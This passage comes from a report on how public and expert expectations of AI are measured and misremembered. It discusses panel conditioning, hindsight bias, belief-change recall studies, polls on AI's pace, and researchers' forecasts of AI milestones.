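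The questionnaire also gave people a reason to say no, because a yes led to more questions. Dubèl and colleagues removed anyone who switched from yes to no, but that rule can't catch people who already knew this and said no from the start. They would be counted as unaware, making awareness look lower than it was. The rule may also have removed a few people who had honestly forgotten the name.

### A test in Australia

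Pennay and colleagues looked for conditioning in Life in Australia, a randomly recruited panel whose members answered the same survey about social cohesion every July from 2018 to 2021. Of the 4,519 people who took part, the analysis covers the 1,333 who answered all four times. The study doesn't concern AI, but it is one of the few detailed tests of whether repeated questioning makes opinions firmer.

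If people had thought more carefully between waves, each person's answers should have become more consistent from year to year. Across 28 repeated questions, the link between one year's answers and the next grew stronger for 15 and weaker for 13, but only two of the increases and three of the decreases were statistically significant. The researchers also checked whether pairs of questions about the same subject, such as pride in the Australian way of life and a sense of belonging, became better measures of that subject over time. Of five pairs, two improved, two did not change significantly and one got worse.

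People's answers became more socially acceptable over time, although Pennay and colleagues had expected them to become more willing to give answers that others might disapprove of as they grew used to the survey. On 13 questions about immigration, inequality and discrimination, the average score for socially acceptable answers rose from 3.28 in 2018 to 3.39 in 2021, on a scale from 1 to about 4.8. Over the three years, 43% of people moved on balance towards more acceptable answers, 23% moved away from them and 35% showed no net change. The researchers suggest that members may come to feel that they belong to the panel and want to make a good impression.

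This rise is small, and repeated questioning may not explain it. About three quarters of it came in the last year, between July 2020 and July 2021. An effect of repeated questioning would more likely build up steadily or appear mostly at the second interview. The COVID-19 pandemic may also have changed how Australians felt about immigration or inequality. Everyone in the analysis had answered the same number of times, so there were no first-time respondents to compare them with.

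Studies that compare experienced members with newer ones have found mixed but mostly small effects. Pennay and colleagues describe a study of Germany's GESIS panel that compared people answering 23 sensitive questions for the first time with others answering them for the second. The experienced group skipped more of the questions, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Pew Research Center found no evidence that conditioning had biased its own panel's figures on news consumption, political discussion, party support or voting, though joining the panel did slightly increase voter registration.

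These results are only partly reassuring for AI panels. Most people already have some view of immigration or of a political party, so another question about it gives them little to think about. Many had no view of AI in 2022, and a first questionnaire might have led them to form one. The Danish panel shows no sign of this, since the share answering "don't know" barely changed between 2022 and 2024, but any effect may have faded over those two years.

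None of the AI panels seems to have tested for conditioning directly. A pollster could test for it by asking AI questions of a random half of a panel in one wave and of everyone in the next. Both halves would have lived through the same news, so a difference in the second wave would show the effect of having been asked before. The comparison would be cleanest if few people dropped out between waves.

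### The same problem without a panel

Fresh samples avoid attrition, but the mix of people who agree to answer can still change between waves. If a launch makes enthusiasts more willing to take a survey about AI, the total becomes more favourable even if no one changes their mind. Pew is partly protected because people join its panel before they know what the surveys will be about. In July 2023, when it asked about ChatGPT, 86% of the members it sampled replied. If the other 14% had differed from them by 10 points on some question, the result would have been off by only 1.4 points. The risk is greater for one-off surveys that tell people the topic in the invitation.

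People who post on social media are not a sample chosen to represent the public, so a change in who is posting can easily look like a change of opinion. Suppose 100 people post about ChatGPT in December and 60 of them are positive. In January the same 100 people post again with the same views, along with 100 newcomers, 40 of whom are positive. The positive share falls from 60% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

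Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this happened on Twitter after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 3.8 million posts by 1.6 million users between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. A language model classified each post as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT and inferred users' occupations from their profiles. Overall, 31% of the posts were positive, 51% neutral and 18% negative.

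People who joined the conversation later were less positive on average. People whose jobs require more writing tended to join late and were less likely to post something positive, while people whose jobs require more programming tended to join early. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the conversation became more critical because sceptical people joined it, not because early posters changed their minds.

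The first part of that conclusion has good support, but the second is less certain. The analysis compares early joiners with late joiners and doesn't track how each person's posts changed. It also gives each user one average score for the whole period, which would hide a change from delight in December to disappointment in January. Users posted only 2.4 times each on average, so many would have posted too little to show a change anyway.

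Another of the study's results fits the explanation less well. Users in more individualistic countries, such as Sweden and the United Kingdom, tended to join earlier but were also more negative, which would have made the conversation more critical at the start. The growing criticism must therefore have come from other differences between early and late joiners, or from people who changed their minds. Comparing the December and January posts of users active in both months would help show which.

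## How people misremember their earlier views

Researchers who run a panel can look up what its members thought before a release. Pollsters without such a record can only ask retrospective questions about what people thought then. The answers may contain recall bias, a systematic error in what people report about their earlier views.

Psychologists have studied two ways people misremember their earlier views. The first is hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how well they predicted it. The second is a tendency to remember past opinions as closer to current ones than they were. Suppose a woman felt relaxed about AI in 2021 and gave a 20% chance that computers would soon write fluent essays. By 2026 computers can write such essays, and she is worried about AI. If she remembers having given a 40% chance, that is hindsight bias. If she remembers already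 being worried in 2021, that is the second error, which she could make even if nothing had happened to show whether her worry was justified.

### "I knew it would happen"

People who say they knew something all along may mean different things. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three parts: memory distortion, which is misremembering one's own forecast; inevitability, the belief that nothing else could have happened; and foreseeability, the belief that one could have seen it coming. Only memory distortion is about what a person said earlier, so it is the only part that can be checked against a recorded answer. A person can also believe an event was inevitable without believing it was foreseeable. *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (Giroux, Derksen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who thinks international travel and trade made a pandemic inevitable but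 doesn't believe they could have foreseen it.

It can be correct to rate an event as more likely after it has happened. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) describes an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Somebody draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two red and two blue, so the estimated chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimate should rise, to 57% if every mix of colours was equally likely at the start. A person who then says that blue was a little likelier than they had thought is reasoning correctly, but they are misremembering if they claim to have said 57% before the draw.

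Psychologists test for hindsight bias in two ways. In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn the outcome and then try to recall their forecast. In the hypothetical design, one group estimates how likely an event was without knowing the outcome, and another group learns the outcome but tries to answer as if it hadn't. The hypothetical design is easier to run because participants don't have to return for a second session, but it can't show whether people remember their own views correctly.

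### Forecasts of Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union

In 1972, when US President Richard Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth ran the first well-known test of how people remember their own forecasts. Before a visit, students in Israel estimated the probability of each of 15 possible outcomes, including a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong and an agreement with the Soviet Union on a joint space programme.

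Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to fill in the questionnaire again with the probabilities they had originally given. If they had forgotten a figure, they were to give the one they would have given at the time. Finally, the students said which events they believed had happened. This was useful because they often disagreed with one another and with press reports.

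For events they believed had happened, 74% of students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities, a share close enough to half to be chance. The bias also seemed to grow with time. For events that students believed had happened, 67% showed it after two weeks and 84% after several months. This comparison is weak because it counts one class of 41 students twice, and even so the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

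This study also lost many participants. 53% of the students who made forecasts were in class for the recall stage, and only some of the others replied by post.

Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had never made a forecast what they would have predicted before the visit. Judged against the other students' typical forecasts, about two thirds erred in the same direction on events they believed had happened. Most people who now describe what they expected of AI are like this group, because nobody asked them for a forecast in 2021.

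The students' errors in remembering their predictions made the past look less surprising than it had been. They reported that one in ten of the events they had originally called impossible took place. Yet hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who forget they were surprised will not learn to expect future surprises.

Later writers often illustrate the study with Nixon's meeting with Mao in Beijing. According to Bernstein (2016), students who had thought the meeting unlikely later recalled having thought it likely. The 1974 report lists the meeting among its examples but gives no separate result for it, so Bernstein's account is better read as an illustration of the general pattern.

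### How far memory moves

A standard index expresses the error as a share of the distance between the forecast and the outcome:

(original − recalled) / (original − outcome)

The outcome counts as 100% if the event happened and 0% if it didn't. Suppose someone gave an event a 20% chance, it happened, and they now recall having said 40%. The index is (20 − 40)/(20 − 100) = 0.25, so their memory has moved a quarter of the way from the forecast to the outcome. A value of 0 means perfect recall, 1 means the person remembers having been certain of the outcome, and a negative value means their memory has moved away from the outcome.

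| Original forecast | What happened | Recalled forecast | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Event occurred | 40% | 0.25 |
| 20% | Event occurred | 10% | −0.125 |
| 70% | Event did not occur | 56% | 0.2 |
| 95% | Event occurred | 90% | −1 |

In the last row, the person's memory is off by only five points, but the index takes an extreme value because the forecast was so near the outcome. A few such people can distort an average, so the median is safer. The index is undefined for anyone whose forecast matched the outcome exactly.

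Forgetting can also look like hindsight bias. Someone who gave an event a 5% chance and has forgotten that estimate will probably guess a higher number, because there is little room below 5%. If the event happened, the guess will be closer to the outcome than the original estimate was. Researchers usually control for this by revealing the outcomes of only some events, then comparing how people recall their estimates for those events and for the rest.

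The Nixon study had no such comparison, but its data allow a rough substitute. Across all events, Fischhoff and Beyth's fitted line implies that students who had given an event a 20% chance typically recalled giving it about 27%. They recalled about 61% for events they believed had happened and about 20% for events they believed had not. Forgetting alone wouldn't make students' recall depend on what they believed had happened.

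### How large hindsight bias usually is

Hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows that an event happened gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't know.

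*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, called the overall effect small and estimated it as a correlation of 0.17. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the reviews roughly agree.

Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge. Blank and colleagues give the example of whether the story of Aladdin came from Persia or China. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. A model release is a real event that many people consider good or bad, so 0.39 is probably too high an estimate for memories of AI forecasts.

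It is unclear whether researchers can prevent the bias. In Guilbault and colleagues' analysis, studies that tried to reduce it didn't find smaller effects. Eight years later, Roese and Vohs were more hopeful about asking people to think of other explanations for what happened, and so of other ways it could have turned out.

### Opinions that have changed

In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman, high-school students gave their views on bussing children to different schools to achieve racial integration. They then discussed it in small groups where everyone agreed with them except one person working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the other side. The students' opinions moved towards this person's. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to what they had really said, according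 to Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*.

In a 1986 study, the political scientist Gregory Markus found a similar error outside the laboratory. Members of an American panel had stated their political opinions in 1973. When they tried to recall those opinions in 1982, their memories leaned towards their current ones.

Wolfe and Williams measured the error in two experiments. They studied factual beliefs rather than attitudes, so their results are more relevant to expectations about AI than those of the bussing study.

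In one study, American undergraduates rated how effective spanking is as a way to discipline a child, on a scale from 1 to 9. Those with a clear opinion either way were invited back six to eleven weeks later to read a text that argued for or against spanking. They then rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating. The table reverses the scale for students who initially believed in spanking, so that 1 always means the strongest support for a student's original view.

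| Average position | First answer | After reading | First answer as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (128 people), text against their belief | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, text supporting their belief | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2 (117 people), text against their belief | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, text supporting their belief | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text changed their position by 1.79 points but remembered a change of only 0.44. They remembered their first answer as three quarters of the way to their new position. The proportion was the same in the second experiment.

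Part of this error is unrelated to changing one's mind. Because the researchers invited only people with firm answers, anyone who misremembered their answer was likely to recall a milder one. In both experiments, even students who read a text supporting their own view recalled their first answer as 0.42 points milder than it was, which shows the size of this effect. In the first experiment, reading an opposing text instead of a supporting one moved beliefs by a further 1.37 points and recall by a further 0.93, or 68% as much. In the second experiment, the proportion was 62%. Students therefore failed to remember roughly two thirds of their real change of mind.

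Students who remembered the text better were no more accurate about their own earlier belief, so inattention alone doesn't explain the error. But the procedure may have enlarged it, because the students stated their current belief on paper immediately before trying to recall the old one. A pollster could avoid this by asking about the earlier belief first.

### Why people start from the present

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation for both the errors above and their opposite. People rarely store an old opinion in memory, so they rebuild it by starting from what they think now and adjusting according to a theory of how such opinions change. Most people assume that their views on social questions are stable, so they adjust very little. Those who have changed their minds therefore underestimate how much their views changed.

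The same process can make people remember too much change. Someone who is convinced that ChatGPT changed everyone's view of AI may take their present worry, subtract what they think ChatGPT added, and conclude that they used to be unworried. If they were already fairly worried in 2021, they remember a larger change than the one that happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth had suggested something similar for forecasts. A student might start with how likely the event seems now and adjust downwards, or try to reconstruct what they knew before the visit. Either way, the adjustment is usually too small. Their account differs in that people start from an outcome rather than an opinion.

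Ross's account can explain a memory error in either direction after the fact, so to test it, researchers have to find out beforehand whether people think their opinions are stable. According to *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians recalled their earlier political views, Ross accepted that people use such beliefs only under some conditions but didn't explore those conditions. That gap matters when the world has changed as much as people's opinions have. Someone recalling what they thought of AI in 2021 has to remember a time when the term suggested quite different products.

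There is also evidence that people don't always infer their earlier views from their current ones. Some members of the German panel described earlier could remember their previous answers, although most could not after four months. Wolfe and Williams found in three earlier studies that when researchers ask people whether their attitudes have changed, the replies match the measured changes only inconsistently.

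### When the outcome is a shock

A surprising enough outcome may reverse hindsight bias. In 1997 Chezy Ofir and David Mazursky argued that people astonished by an event take their astonishment as proof that they hadn't expected it. They say they would never have expected it, rather than that they knew it all along, and may remember giving it a lower probability than they did.

The Nixon study contains a hint of this. In the class that forecast both visits, about 60% of students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed never happened. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that the visits were notable for what didn't come of them, and that the students remembered being surprised by that.

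Roese and Vohs conclude from later experiments that surprise can strengthen hindsight bias, but only if people find a coherent explanation for the surprising event. A surprised person looks for reasons, and the better the reasons they find, the more obvious the event seems in hindsight.

In the summer of 2020, Giroux and colleagues asked people in Canada and the United States to estimate how many COVID-19 cases and deaths six countries would have two months later. After the two months, the researchers told them the actual totals and asked them to recall their estimates. Among the 175 people in the analysis, the recalled estimates were closer to the actual totals than the original ones by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Yet they rated the pandemic as unforeseeable, about one point below the midpoint of an eight-point scale.

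People can say "I never saw it coming" while remembering their own forecasts as closer to what happened than they were. This is less contradictory than it seems, because the forecasts were about case numbers and the ratings were about the pandemic as a whole. The size of the memory error is also uncertain, because each recall question showed the true total just before asking for the old estimate, and a programming error left the researchers with no items that withheld the total.

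### What the mechanisms predict for a surprising technology

When a technology arrives sooner than most people expected, these mechanisms would make a retrospective survey understate the change in public opinion in some cases and overstate it in others.

| Mechanism | When it applies | What people would remember | Change in opinion looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | The technology is here and people can explain why | "I gave it a good chance" | Too small |
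| Unresolved surprise | The technology is here and people can't explain it | "I would never have expected it" | Too large |
| Present opinion, assumed to be stable | People's opinion has changed | "I have always been worried" | Too small |
| Present opinion, assumed to be new | People think that the release changed their mind | "I used to be relaxed about it" | Too large |

The two rows about outcomes apply to only some expectations about AI. People can now see that a computer can write an essay, but they can't yet know whether AI will leave the country with fewer jobs in 2046. When they try to recall an earlier forecast like that, they have only their present opinion to start from. People also disagree about whether some outcomes, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, have already happened. Researchers surveying people about those outcomes should ask, as Fischhoff and Beyth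 did, what respondents believe has happened, because that belief biases their memory.

People may also forget that they were surprised. In the weeks after ChatGPT's launch, many people probably had no idea how it was possible. By 2026 the press had explained it many times, usually as the natural result of more data and more computing power. If Roese and Vohs are right that a good story makes an event seem predictable in hindsight, some people who were amazed in 2022 should by now remember having expected it. Personal losses could counteract this. Giroux and colleagues note that people may call a bad outcome unforeseeable to avoid blame for not having prepared, and a translator who has lost work to AI has such a motive.

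Errors this large could hide most of a real change in opinion. Pew found that concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, the largest shift in its series. If recall had erased two thirds of that rise, as it did with the change in belief among Wolfe and Williams's students, a survey asking people in August 2023 to recall their earlier views would have shown a rise of about five points. This is only an illustration, since the students were recalling a belief on a different subject that had changed within the hour.

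### Memories of the pandemic

The closest real-world parallel comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*, Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) reported four studies with a total of 10,776 people in 11 countries. They found that people's memories of how risky the virus had seemed, how much they had trusted institutions and how they had protected themselves depended strongly on what they thought at the time of recall.

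In the German data, unvaccinated people with strong feelings about vaccination tended to remember rating their risk lower than they had, while vaccinated people tended to remember rating it higher (Medical Xpress, 2023). Sprengholz and colleagues found more of this bias among people who identified strongly with being vaccinated or unvaccinated.

Everybody had lived through the same pandemic, so its outcome can't easily explain why people misremembered in opposite directions. People working out their earlier opinions from their present ones would explain these errors well. Hindsight bias is still possible, because the two camps may have disagreed about how the pandemic turned out. Someone who thinks the virus turned out to be mild and someone who thinks it was a disaster would each remember their earlier view as closer to what they believe happened, as the students in 1972 did.

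If memories of AI follow the same pattern, people who are now alarmed will remember having been more alarmed than they were, and people who are now enthusiastic will remember having been more enthusiastic. If half the public overstated its earlier worry by ten points and the other half understated it by ten, the national average would be correct, but the two halves would appear to have disagreed for much longer than they really had.

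Such errors can carry over into politics. Sprengholz and colleagues found that biased recall was associated with how people judged governments' actions during the pandemic, how willing they were to follow the rules in a future one, and how much they wanted politicians and scientists punished.

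## What people now say they used to expect of AI

Pollsters who have no record of people's earlier views can still ask whether AI has surprised them. The best-known example is from March 2026, when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 American adults whether the pace of AI development was moving "faster than you expected", "not as fast" or "about as fast".

| Group | Faster | About as fast | Not as fast | Don't know or no answer | Very concerned about AI |
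|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 51% | 38% | 8% | 4% | 38% |
| Women | 56% | 32% | 7% | 5% | 44% |
| Men | 45% | 43% | 8% | 4% | 32% |
| Democrats | 58% | 34% | 6% | 3% | 49% |
| Independents | 50% | 37% | 9% | 4% | 42% |
| Republicans | 51% | 38% | 7% | 5% | 28% |
| Born 1928–1945 | 42% | 34% | 9% | 14% | 31% |

Çelebi (2026), in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, credited Quinnipiac's 51% to the poll that YouGov ran for *The Economist* on 9–11 May. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* named Quinnipiac in the body, but its opening summary put the 51% beside YouGov's 71% for "too fast" without giving a source for either.

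The 51% figure on past expectations comes from Quinnipiac, though Çelebi credited it to The Economist/YouGov (2026). That poll included four questions about AI, covering its pace, whether everyone would gain economically, the jobs of the respondent's family and the long-term outlook. None was about what people had expected. The poll's own 51% is the share who were pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society. Çelebi also credited Quinnipiac with YouGov's finding that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac's figure was 70%.

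The question doesn't appear among those Quinnipiac University repeated from its 2023 and 2025 polls, and no other pollster seems to have asked it earlier, so the 51% is a single reading. Even more people might have said "faster" in the spring of 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, but there is no way to check.

### Does "faster than I expected" mean "I expected slower progress"?

It is uncertain whether most Americans used to expect slower progress. Respondents may have had no expectation, or may misremember the one they had. They may also take "AI development" to mean something other than what AI can do, or may simply be using the question to say that AI makes them uneasy.

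Many people probably had no expectation of how fast AI would progress. In the same poll, 19% said they knew hardly anything about AI, yet only 4% didn't answer the question about pace. So at least 15% of adults compared AI's progress with their earlier expectations despite saying they hardly know the subject. Among the oldest group in the table, the figure is at least 36%. Quinnipiac didn't offer "I had no expectation" as an answer, and people rarely volunteer an answer that isn't on the list.

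Even specialists may make up an expectation when asked for one. In 2016, as in the later surveys, AI researchers gave a far later date for machines outperforming people at every occupation than at every task. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suspects that many of them had never thought about the question in those terms. If so, the public is even less likely to have had a particular pace of AI progress in mind.

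Memory errors could have made the 51% figure too high or too low. Hindsight bias would lead people to say that AI had developed about as fast as they expected, while a surprise they couldn't explain would lead them to say "faster". The answers of the 38% who say AI has kept to their expectations are therefore no more reliable than those of the 51% who say it hasn't. The question also doesn't give a starting date, so one person may be thinking of 2015 and another of last year.

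"The pace of AI development" could also mean how quickly AI is spreading. A teacher whose pupils all started using chatbots within a year might well say "faster" without having a view on whether the chatbots had improved. Someone who has read a lot about new data centres might also say "faster".

Unease probably explains some of the answers about pace. Interviewers asked that question right after asking how excited and how concerned people were, and 80% said they were at least somewhat concerned. Women were more likely than men to be very concerned, and they were also more likely to say "faster", by 11 points with a margin of error of about 7. But unease can't explain all of the answers, because independents were much more likely than Republicans to be very concerned, yet the two groups answered the pace question almost identically.

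People also seem to distinguish "faster than I expected" from "too fast". In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and other polls that year, roughly 60% to 70% said AI was moving too fast, compared with the 51% in Quinnipiac's poll who said it was moving faster than they had expected. Someone can expect rapid progress and still dislike it. The 51% is decent evidence of how AI's speed struck people in March 2026, but weak evidence of what they had believed before.

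### The public's forecast from 2023

In the 2023 AIMS supplement, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in two years, which meant mid-2025. If the public expected AGI by then, it is odd that half of Americans said in March 2026 that AI was ahead of their expectations.

The two results can both be true because the median leaves out everyone who said "never", and half of the rest gave a date at least as late as the median. Suppose that 20 people in 100 said "never", 40 said two years or less and 40 said more than two. Then 60 of the 100 expected AGI later than mid-2025 or not at all, and they could include all of the 51% who now say "faster".

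It is harder to explain why only 8% said "not as fast". In this example, 40 people in 100 expected AGI by mid-2025. Any of them who had meant a machine that can match people at everything, and who thought in March 2026 that no such machine existed, should have given that answer. Some may have thought that AGI had already arrived, or have meant something much less capable by the term, which the survey left undefined. Others may have given a round number in 2023 and forgotten it.

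People may also have been comparing AI with an older expectation. Someone astonished by ChatGPT in 2022 could have revised their forecast to two years by the summer of 2023, and still have been thinking of what they believed before ChatGPT when Quinnipiac called. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show how common this was.

### Reported change and measured change

Pollsters have also asked people directly whether their opinion of AI has changed over the past year.

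| Survey | Asked about | More negative | More positive | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, July 2024 | Generative AI tools | 40% | 17% | – |
| YouGov, US, August 2024 | Generative AI tools | 40% | 16% | 29% |
| EMI Research Solutions, early 2025 | AI | 22% | 33% | 45% |

The July figures come from YouGov's *Has public perception of generative AI shifted*, which covered 17 countries and territories. The August figures come from YouGov's *Two in five Americans hold a more negative view of gen AI*. Going by these reports, American opinion should have become much worse between the summers of 2023 and 2024, because people who said their view had become more negative outnumbered those who said it had become more positive by more than two to one.

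Repeated surveys did not find this. Concern hardly changed over those twelve months in Pew Research Center's yearly series (2026). Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in spring 2024, in a survey of 5,835 adults, and was still 31% in 2025.

These results don't strictly contradict what people told YouGov. In 2023, 52% of Americans were already in Pew's most negative category, so they could have grown more worried without changing their answer. The 40% who reported souring could all be in that group. The YouGov answers are harder to reconcile with Gallup's nine-point fall. For both to be right, many of the 16% who had warmed to AI must have stopped answering "more harm", while almost nobody who had soured started to. YouGov also asked about tools such as ChatGPT, and a person can tire of those while worrying less about AI in general.

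YouGov's and Gallup's findings also differ by age. YouGov reports a more favourable shift among Generation Z (34%) than among millennials (16%). Gallup found that most of the measured improvement came from people over 30, while the views of younger adults hardly changed.

A simpler explanation is that many people reported their present opinion when asked how it had changed. A person who dislikes AI in August 2024 and has no clear memory of August 2023 may choose "more negative" because it sounds critical. That would fit the mismatch Wolfe and Williams found between reported and measured change.

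Survey results may also depend on which panel respondents come from. Half a year after YouGov's polls, EMI Research Solutions (2025), a company that supplies survey samples, found that more people reported an improved opinion of AI than a worsened one, the reverse of YouGov's result. Pew's and Gallup's series were almost flat around that time, so they don't show a turn towards AI that could explain the reversal. EMI drew its respondents from several online panels, and the share reporting an improved opinion ranged from 20% in one panel to 43% in another, a wider range than the 17-point gap between EMI's overall figure and YouGov's. EMI sells a service that blends panels, so it has an interest in showing that they differ, but the AIMS researchers also found large differences between volunteer samples.

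The same caution applies to the Danish patients who said ChatGPT had changed their view of AI. Most of the people in the wider study who later used ChatGPT had been positive about AI before the tool existed, so such accounts need checking against people's earlier answers.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who gave the talk, argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The paper is not a study of memory, though it could be mistaken for one.

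Attendees scanned a code and answered questions before the talk began, then answered the same questions afterwards. Of about 180 people present, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The study is a very short panel, so it measures change without relying on anyone's memory.

People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer. Kestin and Soares accept that people who have just heard such a talk may feel some pressure to report a higher risk. The audience had also chosen to come,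 and its average before the talk was far higher than the 5% median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

Only one question was about the past. After the event, attendees rated how much they had heard "before today" about arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The study's most striking result depends on their answers. Of the 15 who said they had heard a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

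Kestin and Soares conclude that newcomers were the most open to persuasion. But they asked about familiarity only in the second survey, after the talk. People shaken by the talk might have decided that they must have known little beforehand, while people who heard nothing surprising might have decided that they had already known it all. That would produce the same pattern even if familiarity had no effect. Asking about familiarity in the first survey would have ruled this out. If the second survey had also asked people what probability they had given an hour earlier, it would have been the first test of how well people remember their own views on AI.

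### What AI researchers wrote down

People often say that nobody saw ChatGPT coming. Written forecasts are the best check on this claim, because nobody can revise them afterwards. The largest set comes from the surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2016 and 2022, researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. The table gives the median year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of succeeding, and the year Alexander judged that it had succeeded. His list stops in 2023.

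| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay for high school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
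| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander calls the 2016 forecasts "just right". By his count, the researchers were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only one result fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as beating champions at poker. ChatGPT was the first to reach five of the nine, about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

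The newsletter Planned Obsolescence uses the same surveys to argue that most experts were surprised. It accepts that the 2016 forecasts were reasonable on the whole, but notes that progress was slower than forecast in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. The six early and six late results therefore partly reflect errors that cancelled out. Even the 2016 forecasts mostly predicted that the abilities that made ChatGPT famous would arrive later than they did, except for essay writing.

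Alexander's explanation also weakens his praise for the 2016 group. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. He suggests that researchers tend to pick a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. A person who always says "about seven years" would be exactly right about essays when asked in 2016 and badly wrong when asked in 2022, without foreseeing anything.

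The grading is also uncertain. Alexander warns that it is hard to say when AI first achieved something, and his lists are inconsistent. He counts transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video as achieved when he grades the 2016 forecasts, but not when he grades the 2022 ones. Both came earlier than forecast in 2016, so without them the number of early milestones would fall from six to four. Later events have also changed the score. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had proved new theorems of the standard the survey described, about 40 years before the date forecast in 2016 and 11 years before the one forecast in 2022.

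Forecasting contests were easier to judge because they used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that anyone can mark. In mid-2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged for experienced forecasters to predict the best AI scores as of June 2022. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, they predicted about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower than theirs. A year later he forecast the scores for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his range.

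Planned Obsolescence also cites experts who later said they had been surprised. One of them, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, recalled thinking that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Memory can distort these accounts, as it can the public's answers to Quinnipiac, so they are weaker evidence than the written forecasts.

The claim that "nobody saw it coming" is too strong for 2016, when the median researcher predicted the right year for the essay milestone, but it is close to true for the summer of 2022. If specialists were that far off three months before ChatGPT, much of the public was quite plausibly surprised too. However, the researchers' forecasts don't show what the public expected, and nobody asked the public to predict dates for the same milestones.

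### A study that could test people's memory

No study seems to have asked people to recall their earlier recorded answers about AI. Several existing survey panels could do this cheaply because they already have those answers.

| Panel | Earlier answer on record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's American panel | Excited or concerned, December 2022; effect on jobs, August 2024 | Some members have answered the same question several times since |
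| Danish adults | Benefits or risks of AI in healthcare, spring 2022 and 2024 | Average age of 65 |
| Dutch LISS panel | AlgoSoc's questions on AI, from March 2024 | Nothing from before ChatGPT |

Pew's panel is the best of the three for studying the rise in concern, because its members answered in December 2022, just before concern rose. Only the Danish panel has answers from before ChatGPT to a question about benefits and risks that has stayed the same. AlgoSoc could add a recall question to its sixth wave, due around the end of 2026, to find out how people remember the months before GPT-5.

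The question has to ask people for their old answer, not for a general impression. Pew might ask, "In December 2022 we asked whether AI in daily life made you feel more excited or more concerned. Which answer do you think you gave?" Respondents would see the original options plus "I can't remember", and a follow-up would ask anyone who couldn't remember for their best guess. The wording shouldn't mention ChatGPT, because that would invite people to tell a story about how it changed them. Panel members shouldn't know about the question in advance.

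Three comparisons would help to separate the possible errors:

- Half the members, chosen at random, would give their current opinion first, and the other half would recall the old one first. Stating a current opinion may drag the memory towards it.
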